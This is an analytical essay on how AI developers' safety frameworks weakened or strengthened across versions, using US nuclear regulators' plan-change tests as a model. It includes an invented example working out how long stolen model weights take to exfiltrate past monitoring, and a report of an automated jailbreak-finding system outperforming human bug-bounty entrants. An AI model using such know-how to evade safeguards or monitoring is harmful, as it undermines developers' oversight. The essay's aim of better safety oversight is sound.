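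In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Tobia asked participants for the average, ideal or reasonable amount of various things that matter in law, including attorneys' fees, loan interest rates and the time allowed to accept a contract. The reasonable amount consistently fell between the average and the ideal. For the delay before a criminal trial, people put the average at 17 weeks, the ideal at 7 and the reasonable at 10.

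On those numbers, "reasonable" lies 70 percent of the way from the average to the ideal. If people always used that weighting, and the average delay grew to 27 weeks while the ideal stayed at 7, the reasonable delay would rise to 13 weeks. Tobia didn't test this, but his results suggest that if safeguards got worse across the industry, people could take "reasonable safeguards" to require less, even though no developer had changed a word. Comparing two versions of a text can't detect this change.

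### Google DeepMind's safety case

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a safety case for any model that reaches a misuse threshold. A safety case is an argument, open to scrutiny, that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an appropriate level. Version 3.0 (September 2025) softened the rule on keeping this argument up to date, and version 3.1 (April 2026) adjusted it again.

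| Subject | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case after release | "Will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "May be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | "May be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" |
| Safeguards after release | "May be updated as well" | "May be updated", on the same condition | "May be updated" |
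| Information to draw on | Misuse incidents, continued testing, monitoring statistics and updated threat analysis | "Post-market monitoring" | Post-market monitoring, including information about incidents |
| Review of material changes to the safety case | No specific equivalent | "Will be submitted" for internal review | "Will be submitted" for internal review |
| Uses that need approval first | General public release | Any external release; for AI research risks, large internal uses too | Any external release; for AI research and misalignment risks, high-risk internal uses too |

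Google DeepMind would break version 2.0 of its framework if it never updated the safety case after a release, but under version 3.0 it could learn of a serious new jailbreak, leave the safety case unchanged and still comply. Version 3.0 is weaker on this point even if "may be updated if deemed necessary" is read generously, to mean that Google DeepMind will update the safety case whenever an update is necessary. An update that used to be compulsory would still depend on somebody's judgment, and the text doesn't say whose.

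Version 3.1 removes "if deemed necessary" but keeps "may", so it doesn't restore the duty. A screener who noticed only that a softening phrase was removed might wrongly report an improvement.

The loss of the four information sources in version 3.0 is also easy to exaggerate. Version 2.0 said only that Google DeepMind "should" review its safeguards periodically, and it used "like" to introduce the sources as examples of information to draw on. The loss of "periodically" may matter more. Version 3.0 requires a review of the framework at least once a year, but sets no schedule, even a vague one, for reviewing the safeguards on a particular model after release.

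Some changes made Google DeepMind's framework firmer. Version 2.0 required approval of the safety case only before a release to the general public, while version 3.0 requires it before any external release. The company also removed a warning that its adoption of the framework "may depend" on whether other companies adopted similar protocols. That warning had given it a way out of every other commitment in the framework.

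In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that if the available safeguards weren't good enough, its response "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. Version 3.0 also deletes this statement, but that removed no duty because the company had never promised to stop. It still can't deploy a model until it approves the safety case. Overall, versions 2.0 and 3.0 are incomparable, though the safeguards after release are definitely weaker in 3.0.

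### xAI's emergency steps

xAI's February 2025 draft set out what the company would do if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. The company has since softened most of these steps.

| Step | February 2025 draft | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall response | "Would take steps to stop or prevent" the event | "May take steps" | "Will investigate", and act "if necessary" |
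| Law enforcement | "Would immediately notify" | "May notify", if xAI thinks it warranted | Will send authorities the reports that the law requires |
| Accounts involved | Would act to revoke access | May act to revoke access | May act to revoke access |
| Dangerous system | Would shut it down temporarily | May shut it down temporarily | May shut it down temporarily |
| Review afterwards | Would hold one | May hold one | May hold one |

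xAI used "would" in the draft because the emergency was hypothetical, as in "if the house caught fire, I would call the fire brigade", so the word doesn't weaken the commitment. But xAI introduced the list as steps it would "potentially" take, so a strict reader could say that each step was optional from the start.

The August version is weaker under either reading. Even if every step in the draft was optional, xAI still had to do something to stop the threat, whereas it could comply with the August version by doing nothing. The August version also removes "immediately" from the promise to notify law enforcement, so xAI could wait as long as it liked before deciding whether to call.

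xAI restored a minimum in June 2026 by promising to investigate critical incidents and imminent threats, so doing nothing would now break the framework. It didn't restore the separate promise to notify law enforcement. SB 53 fills some of that gap, because it requires developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A reviewer should take that into account. A screener comparing the frameworks should still report the change, since the law covers only the incidents it defines and a legislature can amend it.

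### "Reasonable" is rare, but "appropriate" is common

The safeguard clauses in Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and xAI's June 2026 framework don't use the word "reasonable", so neither company promises "reasonable measures" to protect a model. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind promises an early review of its framework if it has "reasonable grounds" to think the framework inadequate, and both companies use "reasonably" to define the risk of harmful manipulation. Anthropic used "reasonable" in version 2.2 of its policy, where, as Stelling and colleagues note, it promised to review, on a "reasonable cadence", how its ASL-3 deployments were performing. Never reviewing them would have broken that promise, but it is hard to say whether a yearly review would have been enough.

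"Appropriate" and similar words have much the same effect. xAI promises "appropriate" safety mitigations, security standards, safety margins and monitoring after release. How much each promise requires depends on the rest of the sentence. In December 2025, xAI tied its "appropriate" security standards to a result, stopping theft by a motivated non-state attacker. In June 2026, it tied them to NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that handle sensitive information, and to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

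An outsider with access could check the June promise more easily than the old one, because the government standard lists controls. But those controls weren't designed with the theft of model weights in mind, and xAI says only that its security is "based on" the standard. It is unclear from the text whether the new wording is stricter.

In Google DeepMind's framework, non-binding wording can matter more than the security level it applies to. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, reports that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks from level 2 on RAND's scale to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. But the company only recommends this level, and it can also accept a risk if it "otherwise assess[es]" that its security is adequate, for example because it matches the security on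 other companies' similar models.

Version 3.0 contained almost the same alternative, so Google DeepMind can raise the recommended level without raising the minimum. If other companies protect similar models at level 2, Google DeepMind could do the same and still comply. A court applying the rule from *The T.J. Hooper* would treat industry practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but Google DeepMind lists it among the factors that can be enough on their own.

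### Are soft words justified?

The best argument for soft wording is that nobody knows which safeguards future models will need, which is also the argument Anthropic made for outcome-based requirements. Google DeepMind likewise says in version 3.1 that it can't always anticipate the right measures for models beyond the current frontier and may choose them once a model reaches a threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn, but they think it is a poor fit for one that outsiders are supposed to enforce.

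Google DeepMind can't predict the next serious attack on its models. This is a good reason to write "appropriate safeguards", but a much weaker reason to write "may", because the company can predict that it will want to review the safety case after an attack. It could promise, for example, to do this within 30 days of a serious incident and to record its reasons if it changes nothing, and it would still be free to choose any safeguard it liked.

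xAI's shutdown clause is harder to defend on these grounds. The clause applies only after xAI has determined that leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase the chance of catastrophe. By then xAI has already weighed the benefits of keeping the system on and found that they don't justify the risk. The word "may" allows it to keep the system running anyway, and uncertainty about future threats doesn't explain why it would need to.

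Weakening the promise to call the police is easier to justify, because an immediate call could be a mistake if the threat turned out to be a false alarm or if disclosing a user's conversations would break privacy law. But xAI could have written an exception for those situations and kept the duty in all others. The word "may" makes the call optional in every case.

Legal exposure is a more serious defence, because SB 53 could penalize a careful company for breaking a promise that a less careful rival never made. Developers might also stop publishing useful detail about their plans if every sentence could end up in court. But a developer that changes "will" to "may" for this reason wants to be able to skip the action without breaking its framework, so it concedes that the new wording requires less, even though it may have a good reason for the change.

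## How nuclear regulators compare old and new versions of a plan

US nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem since 1980. Every nuclear power plant needs an emergency plan covering matters such as who fights fires, who warns local officials and how quickly extra staff arrive. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), an operator can change its plan without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if it has done an analysis showing that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness. The changed plan must also still meet the NRC's regulations.

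The nuclear operator itself compares the old and new versions of its plan, much as an AI developer in California decides whether its own edit is a "material modification". But the NRC has spent decades working out how operators should make the comparison, and much of what it has learned is about wording.

### What counts as a reduction

Before 2011, the rule prohibited unapproved changes that would "decrease the effectiveness" of a plan but didn't define the phrase. According to the Federal Register (2011), some operators asked for approval unnecessarily, and others made changes without getting the approval they needed. Failures to get required approval accounted for a large fraction of the NRC's enforcement actions on emergency preparedness. The NRC tried issuing guidance in 1998 and 2005, and it couldn't agree on a definition with the industry's trade association. It eventually decided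 that more guidance wouldn't help and rewrote the rule.

Under the new rule, a change reduces effectiveness if it lowers the operator's capability to perform an "emergency planning function" during an emergency. The NRC lists the functions that belong to each of its sixteen planning standards. The two functions under the staffing standard, for example, are keeping emergency duties assigned and staffed on every shift and having a process to bring in more people quickly.

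An operator that replaces one measure with another passes the NRC's test if the new measure does the old one's job at least as well. The same change would almost always fail a test of whether the new text permits anything the old text forbade.

Regulatory Guide 1.219 describes an NRC-accepted method for applying the rule, though operators may use other methods. The public draft of the guide's first revision, the NRC's *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015), sets out the method in detail. The NRC issued the final revision in July 2016. In the notice announcing it, which has the same title (2016), the agency said that the revision clarified how the guide applies to permanently closed plants and that the other edits did not change the guide's intent.

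### The comparison, step by step

In the draft, the core of the comparison comes down to five steps:

1. Take each change separately. The operator may group changes only if they are identical, purely editorial, needed to keep the text consistent, or dependent on one another.
2. Find out why the old provision was there.
3. Name the functions it served.
4. Ask whether the capability to perform any of those functions would fall.
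5. Write down the reasons. A ticked box is generally not enough, because nobody can tell from it what the reviewer considered.

The NRC gives the example of a plant whose approved plan describes a fire department inside the protected area, with qualified firefighters on duty around the clock. The operator wants to replace it with a brigade of shift workers who have other duties at the same time, backed by a fire department farther away. The NRC reports only the result of the analysis, but the steps might go as follows.

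The operator can consider the brigade and the distant department together, because one is meant to make up for the other. It then looks up why the plan called for full-time firefighters. If the reason was that the plant is remote, that reason still holds. The old department kept trained people on every shift, ready to respond immediately. Members of the new brigade could be busy elsewhere when the alarm sounds, and the backup has farther to drive. Firefighting would start later, so the capability falls and the operator has to ask for approval. A larger brigade wouldn't necessarily change this, because having more firefighters may not make up for the delay.

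An operator can sometimes remove staff without the change counting as a reduction. In another of the NRC's examples, an operator removes two positions that support the fire brigade after a new staffing analysis shows that the remaining staff can still perform every function in the plan. The NRC adds that this conclusion would have been invalid if the analysis had left out some of the accidents the plan has to cover.

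The second step can decide the outcome, so removing the same commitment from two plants' plans could reduce effectiveness at one and not at the other. Suppose an operator promised more staff on each shift than the NRC's guidance calls for. If it was only being cautious, cutting the extra staff might not reduce effectiveness. But if the extra staff were there because the plant is remote and reinforcements take a long time to arrive, cutting them would reduce effectiveness as long as the plant is still remote.

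In the third step, the operator looks for side effects. If the staff who notify local authorities must now also estimate radiation doses, the operator has to ask not only whether they can do the estimates but also whether notifications will go out late.

The NRC treats emergency planning as a precaution against a range of accidents, so it doesn't consider how likely any one of them is when it judges whether a change makes a plan less effective. An operator therefore can't justify a cut to its emergency plan by arguing that the accident in question is unlikely. AI developers often use this argument to defend a narrower safeguard.

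The NRC also does not assume that a bigger response is better. An operator might replace a procedure that accounts for wind direction with one that automatically evacuates everyone within five miles. This would expose people upwind to the dangers of evacuating without sparing them any radiation, even though it sounds stricter.

### Rules against convenient comparisons

The operator must answer the NRC's question yes or no and can't call a reduction "minor", so Anthropic's description of its insider footnote as "a minor revision" would not have affected the answer. A "yes" means only that the NRC must look at the change first. The NRC may then decide that there was no reduction, that the plan still gives adequate protection despite one, or that the change is unacceptable. The size of the reduction matters at that stage, so the operator doesn't need to estimate it earlier.

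The operator must compare the new plan with the approved plan, not with what it now thinks the plan should have required. The NRC revised its guide because, after four reactors closed permanently in 2013, some operators wrongly assumed that closing a reactor had already changed the basis of the emergency plan, and edited the plan accordingly. Some accidents can no longer happen at a closed reactor, but others can, such as a fire in the pool that holds spent fuel. The NRC expected the operators to start from the approved plan and show that each cut was harmless.

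The NRC treats complying with the regulations and keeping the plan effective as separate tests, and passing one doesn't imply passing the other. An operator that promised more than the regulations require therefore can't justify a reduction by pointing out that the plan still complies. Similarly, an AI developer that promised far more than its competitors has still reduced its requirements if it lowers its commitments to their level.

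The operator also has to check that a series of small changes hasn't made the plan less effective than the approved version. The same check addresses the problem of small reductions adding up in an AI safety framework that changes five times in five months.

Text that moves to a lower-level document stays under the rule. Some operators have moved the details of how they classify emergencies from the plan to large wall charts in the control room. The plant now uses the chart to meet the standard, so changing the chart requires the same analysis as changing the plan. The NRC suggests asking which documents the operator would show an inspector to prove that the plan meets the requirements. Those documents are probably covered. If this check applied to Anthropic's planned security controls or its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a goal that moved out of the main policy would still need a comparison when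 it changed.

The NRC also watches for changes in how a plant measures time. An operator could keep the same deadline for having an emergency center working but start counting later, or stop counting when staff arrive instead of when they are ready to take over. The center would then start working later even though the number in the plan stayed the same. The NRC treats any change that could delay an activity, including a change in how time is measured, as a potential reduction.

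### Security plans and the 1995 letter

Under a neighboring rule, 10 CFR 50.54(p), an operator needs approval for any change that would decrease the effectiveness of its plans for protecting a plant against attack. Here too, it was hard to define what counted as a decrease, and the NRC (1995) tried to settle the question in Generic Letter 95-08.

Until then, the test had been whether a change decreased the plan's overall effectiveness. The letter kept this test, calling it the original criterion, and explained how to apply it. A change passes if the plant can still protect "with high assurance" against the design basis threat, the NRC's official description of the attackers a plant must be able to stop. The change also can't delete or replace any of the security capabilities listed in the regulations. Within these limits, improvements in one area may offset reductions in another, and an operator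 may cut commitments that go beyond the regulations if the plan's overall effectiveness does not decrease.

The letter came with ten changes that the NRC had accepted and ten that it considered unacceptable without its approval. Some of them show how the test treats different kinds of edit:

| Proposed change | NRC's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One armed officer at a vehicle gate instead of two, with an alarm station watching by camera | Acceptable | The camera deters attackers about as well as the second officer |
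| Patrols as seldom as every four hours | Acceptable | Earlier guidance already treated this as enough |
| No four-wheel-drive patrol vehicle | Acceptable | The operator must verify that its response to the threat doesn't rely on one |
| No secondary alarm station | Decrease | The regulations require one |
| No statement of which security posts are armed | Decrease | The NRC couldn't confirm that the plant met the requirements |
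| Escorts for visitors at the operator's discretion | Decrease | It conflicts with the regulations, and the proposal gave no specifics |

The entry on armed posts is the most useful for AI frameworks. The plan had become vague, and although the operator might have kept every post armed, the NRC said it "had to assume" that effectiveness had decreased and told the operator to resubmit the change with the posts specified. A screener can't demand a clearer text from an AI developer, so reporting every vague clause as a reduction would go too far. But it can apply the same burden of proof by refusing to clear a revision until somebody has explained what the vague clause requires.

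The NRC also made the letter less strict while drafting it. NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; 10 CFR 50.54(p) Process for Changes to Security Plans* (1995) was published for comment in June, and the last of its three screening questions was whether a change affected any commitment unique to the site. By October, that question applied only to plants with approved alternatives to the standard requirements, and the test was whether the change lowered overall security performance. An operator could therefore alter a unique commitment and still answer "no".

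The NRC (2014) withdrew the letter because security regulations had changed, particularly on cybersecurity. In a second notice, the NRC (2014) named the letter's replacement, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance on Submitting Security Plan Changes* (2012). Operators can still offset a reduction in one area with an improvement in another.

The industry's guidance is closer to the function-by-function method for emergency plans. Under this guidance, an operator that removes a guard post should list everything the guard did, including jobs unrelated to the change, and show who or what will do each one. The main example is a remotely operated gun that lets a plant employ fewer guards. The gun may cover the same area, but it can't staff a vehicle checkpoint, and the plant also needs a plan for when the gun breaks down.

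The emergency-plan rule is the better model for a screener, because weighing a gain in one area against a loss in another takes expertise and is easy to get wrong. If an AI developer drops outside testing and adds insider monitoring, the screener should flag the loss of outside testing. A reviewer can then use something like the security-plan test to decide whether the overall protection is as good as before.

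### What inspectors check

An operator that makes a change without approval has to report it afterward, within 30 days for an emergency plan and two months for a security plan. NRC staff screen the reported changes to emergency plans and review a sample of those that could reduce effectiveness. This review isn't an approval, so the NRC can still take enforcement action if an inspector later finds that a change did reduce effectiveness. It can also act against an operator whose analysis wasn't thorough enough.

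For security plans, the NRC tells inspectors to compare the operator's list of changes with the latest version in the agency's files, to make sure that the operator submitted everything. It also tells them to read the version that was in force at their last full inspection. In one NRC example, an operator can cut its armed responders (the guards who would fight off an attack) to the legal minimum of ten without approval if its evaluation shows that the plant can still detect, assess, intercept and defeat attackers. Going below ten requires approval whatever the evaluation shows.

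Inspectors have also found reductions that comparing texts would not reveal, because the plan stopped working even though its wording hadn't changed. The 2011 Federal Register notice describes a plant where new concrete security barriers blocked a road that the emergency plan relied on for evacuation. At other plants, staff modified earthquake sensors so that they no longer displayed the reading needed to classify an emergency.

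These procedures could soon change. Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale within 18 months and to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules. Easing those rules could change what a plant has to protect against without changing how two versions of its plan are compared, so the two questions are worth keeping separate when reading any proposal under the order.

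### Trying the test on an AI safeguard

Suppose a developer replaces the first of these invented clauses with the second:

- Old: "Two analysts will monitor outgoing transfers from the model-weight servers at all hours and stop any suspicious transfer within 10 minutes."
- New: "Automated tools will monitor outgoing transfers from the model-weight servers at all hours, and an on-call engineer will respond promptly to alerts."

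The new clause replaces the analysts' watch with tools, two analysts with one engineer, and the 10-minute limit with "promptly". These changes depend on one another, so the screener can consider them together. The screener then finds out why the old clause specified 10 minutes and two people. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the servers can send out at most 1 gigabyte per second. A thief would need about 33 minutes to copy the whole model and would have less than a third of it after 10 minutes. Suppose also that the developer wanted two analysts so that neither could quietly let a transfer through.

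| Function | Old clause | New clause | Does the capability fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a suspicious transfer | Two people watching | Automated tools | Unknown without test results |
| Stop it before the whole model is gone | Within 10 minutes | "Promptly" | Yes, because 40 minutes might comply |
| Keep one dishonest employee from allowing it | Each analyst can see what the other does | One engineer responds | Yes |

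The answer is yes, and the screener should record the two lost functions and the reasons. Even excellent tools wouldn't change the answer, because they would improve only the first function.

Now suppose the developer had instead written that automated tools would cut off any suspicious transfer within one minute, and that only two employees acting together could override them. Under the set comparison, this version would be incomparable with the old one, because it drops the requirement for analysts but requires a faster cutoff. It could still pass the function test. The tools would stop a transfer sooner, and a lone employee still couldn't let one through. If tests showed that the tools detected suspicious transfers at least as reliably as the analysts, the new clause would serve every function of the old one.

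A screener who compares functions can therefore clear a rewritten safeguard that the set comparison can only flag. But the screener has to know why the old clause was there. One who didn't know about the risk of a dishonest analyst might treat the second person as just an extra checker and not notice that the new version had lost a protection against that risk.

### What AI frameworks lack

A nuclear operator can usually find the reason for an old provision in its licensing file, which may include the NRC's questions, the operator's answers and testimony from public hearings. AI developers seldom publish anything comparable. A changelog may explain why the developer removed a safeguard, but the original framework often doesn't explain why it included that safeguard. The screener then has to infer the safeguard's purpose, and the developer can later propose a narrower purpose that the new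 wording satisfies.

Most AI frameworks have no approved version to serve as a baseline. A screener can choose a baseline, such as the last version that experts reviewed in full, and compare every later revision with it. This would catch a series of small reductions, but the developer could call the old version obsolete. The NRC rejected that argument when operators of closed reactors made it.

There is no official list of functions either. The appendix to the EU's Code of Practice comes closest for security, because it pairs measures with objectives. For deployment safeguards, screeners would have to write their own lists, and two careful people could easily write different ones. A group of specialists from the NRC and the industry wrote the NRC's list with input from the public, and operators still misapplied the rule after it was published.

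A bigger problem is that no regulator defines the threat for AI developers. The NRC defines it for nuclear operators, so an operator can't make its security plan look adequate by excluding certain attackers. An AI developer can, as Anthropic did when it excluded more insiders. A screener who checked the safeguards only against the attackers in the new version would find no reduction. The test works only if the screener keeps using the old list of attackers and treats any change to that list as a separate change.

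Finally, most AI frameworks are not subject to inspection. Even in California, no official has to approve a weaker framework before it takes effect. When a nuclear operator answers "yes", the old plan stays in force until the NRC decides, but a new AI framework is usually in force before a screener gives the same answer.

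## Anthropic's security requirements before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge than any revision discussed so far because the company changed both what it promised and which of its statements are promises. This comparison covers its security safeguards, with one deployment safeguard for contrast. The baseline is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite.

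### Plans, recommendations, goals and reports

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's statements about safeguards fall into four groups:

- The company plan covers what Anthropic expects to achieve whatever its competitors do.
- The industry recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks every developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".
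- The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but it grades its own progress in public.
- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

A table lists Anthropic's plan and its recommendations for each capability threshold. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. For models that could dramatically speed up research, it recommends security roughly at level 4 on RAND's scale, which should stop standard operations by leading state agencies. Its own plan at that threshold includes only ambitious security research and closer monitoring of its AI development, with no security level.

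According to an appendix, Anthropic still uses AI Safety Levels to describe the safeguards on its existing models. It no longer uses them to define what future models will need, because it found lists of controls "overly rigid". It prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should address. Version 3.0 therefore still uses the term "ASL-3" but no longer includes ASL-4.

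### The old clauses beside the new

The verdicts below are based only on the text of the policy and the Roadmap. "Reduced" means the new text permits something that version 2.2 ruled out.

| Version 2.2 | Nearest text in 3.0 or the Roadmap | What happened | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal weights | "Maintain or improve on" ASL-3 protections; the Roadmap calls the old result a "goal" | Became a goal | Reduced: attackers could outgrow the protections |
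| Access controls, software checks and monitoring, with details Anthropic "expects" | "A number of noteworthy security controls" | Absorbed into a general phrase | Undetermined: the phrase names no controls |
| Map the threats to the weights | Risk Reports describe threats from the models | Gone | Reduced: the reports need not map routes to the weights |
| Invest enough in security, expected to take 5–10% of staff | Nothing on resources | Gone | Reduced, though the percentage was only an expectation |
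| Plan audits of the security program and report the findings to management | Outside review of some Risk Reports | Replaced | Reduced: a reviewer need not test any controls |
| Document how models on partners' systems meet the standard | Risk Reports describe safeguards for each model covered | Restated generally | Undetermined: a report might not treat partners' systems separately |
| Re-approve the safeguards at least once a year | Executives approve a Risk Report every three to six months | Restated | Not reduced: approval covers the safeguards and comes more often |
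| Pause training, or delete weights, if security falls short and interim measures fail | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Mostly gone | Reduced: Anthropic may otherwise continue |
| Resist theft by states once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Level 4 security for the industry | Became a recommendation | Reduced: Anthropic's own plan sets no such level |
| Apply ASL-3 security to models that help with nuclear or radiological weapons, or replace a junior researcher | ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons only | Partly gone | Reduced: fewer abilities trigger the protections |
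| Treat a model as over the threshold unless Anthropic can show otherwise | Risk Reports discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold | Gone | Reduced: doubt no longer triggers safeguards |

A keyword search would get the threat-mapping row wrong because both versions use the term "threat model". In version 2.2's security section, it means a map of who might steal the weights and how. Version 3.0 defines threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", so a Risk Report could cover biological weapons thoroughly without mentioning theft of the weights.

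The change to the triggers probably matters less in practice than it appears to, because a model able to replace a junior researcher would very likely also have enough biological knowledge to need the ASL-3 protections.

The row on pausing matters much more. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. But it had to keep them otherwise, and if it used this exception it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 reverses the default. Anthropic must delay a "highly capable" model only in these cases:

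- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

In the likeliest situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless, neither condition applies.

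### What "maintain or improve" protects

The main security promise in version 3.0 is that Anthropic will keep "equally or more robust measures over time". This is stricter than the old standard in one respect, because version 2.2 would have allowed Anthropic to drop any security measures beyond what ASL-3 required.

But the old standard also got harder to meet as attackers improved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's controls stop nine in ten serious attempts by criminal groups today, but better hacking tools reduce this to six in ten next year. Anthropic could leave its controls unchanged and still satisfy version 3.0, but it would struggle to call itself "highly protected", as the old standard required. Anthropic accepts this in its Roadmap, saying it can maintain the rigor of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".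 The two versions are therefore incomparable on this point, and a screener should report the loss of the duty to keep up with attackers.

The promise also depends on what protections Anthropic had when it made the promise. The words "ASL-3 protections" link to the May 2025 announcement. In a report on those protections, Anthropic named limits on outgoing data, controls on software and system changes, and a rule that two people authorize certain actions. If the link makes these measures the baseline, Anthropic can't drop the two-person rule without an equally robust substitute. If the link is only background, outsiders have no list to check Anthropic's protections against.

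The promise is even less certain because, according to a footnote, the company column "summarizes commitments drawn from other sections of this policy and associated artifacts" and adds no separate plans. Two passages could be the original commitment. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it "plan[s] to maintain or improve" the protections. In the section on Risk Reports, it says it will keep to the safeguards it has described "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". On the strictest reading, Anthropic could therefore weaken a control and still comply by reporting the change, although it also says it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

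The plain reading of "we will maintain" is better because the footnote describes the column's contents as commitments. But someone could also use the footnote to argue for the other reading, so the screener should record both.

### A filter with a fixed minimum

Version 3.0 made the opposite change to one deployment safeguard, replacing a required outcome with a requirement for filters. Version 2.2 required testing to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently, but it didn't require any particular filter. Version 3.0 requires filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the models that Anthropic trained to block weapons-related requests and answers.

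This is much easier to check than "noteworthy security controls". Somebody with access could run the same attacks against the first classifiers and the current ones and count how many succeed against each. The new clause also rules out replacing the classifiers with a weaker safeguard, even if Anthropic judged it adequate.

However, a fixed minimum doesn't rise as attackers improve. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with human participants in its bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws. The comparison covered 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers, for 24 combinations. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other, in one or two days instead of weeks or months. If attackers build something similar, classifiers only as good as the first ones may not be good enough.

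The verdict for this clause is "reduced" for the required result but a gain for the named measure. A screener could miss the reduction because the new clause is more specific and easier to verify.

### What the compliance framework could restore

Anthropic also makes promises in the separate documents it writes for laws such as SB 53. Its Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025, two months before version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure unreleased model weights, so some security promises belong there even if the voluntary policy changes.

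Whether the compliance framework changes a verdict depends on its wording:

| If the compliance framework... | Effect on the verdicts |
|---|---|
| commits Anthropic to stop the same groups of attackers as ASL-3 | "Highly protected" becomes not reduced |
| requires named controls, such as two-person authorization | The row on controls becomes not reduced for those controls |
| requires audits of the security program | The row on audits becomes not reduced |
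| requires Anthropic to pause or delete weights when security falls short | The row on pausing becomes not reduced |
| only refers to the Responsible Scaling Policy for its standards | None, because Anthropic could lower them by rewriting the policy |

A promise already in the compliance framework before February is evidence that Anthropic kept a duty there when it removed that duty from the policy. If Anthropic added the promise later, there was a period when neither document contained the duty.

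A screener should give two verdicts: one on the policy, which is useful to people who rely on it, and one on everything Anthropic has promised, which is fairer to the company. A clause that moved to the compliance framework could even bind Anthropic more tightly than before, since California can fine the company for a breach.

The Roadmap mostly adds new goals, which could improve security a great deal but don't replace the old clauses. Even if every goal were a firm promise, Anthropic would still not have promised that its security will keep stopping most attackers. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior, including by insiders with access to the weights, whom version 2.2 had excluded. By July 2027, it aims to make a "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal security list.

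### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

The "maintain or improve" clause stayed the same from version 3.0 through Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), four versions later, but Anthropic strengthened outside review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, can now request a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report.

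The triggers changed more, particularly the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That threshold determines when the most ambitious parts of Anthropic's plan apply, when a heavily redacted Risk Report needs outside review, and when the promises about competitors can take effect.

| Version | How fast progress must be |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year, or roughly a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute |
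| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | Twice the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | Twice that rate, and also twice the fastest extended rate observed without such help |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. From version 3.1 on, Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

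A hypothetical example shows what changed between versions 3.1 and 3.4. Suppose the fastest progress without AI help was a 9-fold gain per year, and that progress without AI would now slow to 4-fold per year. With AI help, it reaches 16-fold. By Anthropic's definition this is twice the expected rate, because two years at 4-fold give 4 × 4 = 16, so it could meet the test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). Under version 3.4, progress would also have to reach 81-fold, which equals two years at the 9-fold rate (9 × 9).

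Version 3.4 also requires that the trend "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration, where 3.1 used "could lead". Both edits narrow the trigger, which reduces the required safeguards. Anthropic openly explained the first edit, saying it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and that AI offsetting a slowdown elsewhere doesn't qualify. That aim is reasonable, but the safeguards would still apply later than under 3.1.

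The change from 3.0 to 3.1 is harder to classify because the baseline moved from a fixed historical period to an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anthropic said on its website that the edit didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but said in the changelog for the same version that it involved "some substantive changes".

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old text covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new text broadens the threshold to include damage comparable to COVID-19, but narrows it to models that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Whether this reduces the required safeguards is undetermined, because it depends on whether a given model would meet the old or the new threshold first.

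### Anthropic reaches the research threshold

The difference between the old and new policies soon mattered in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

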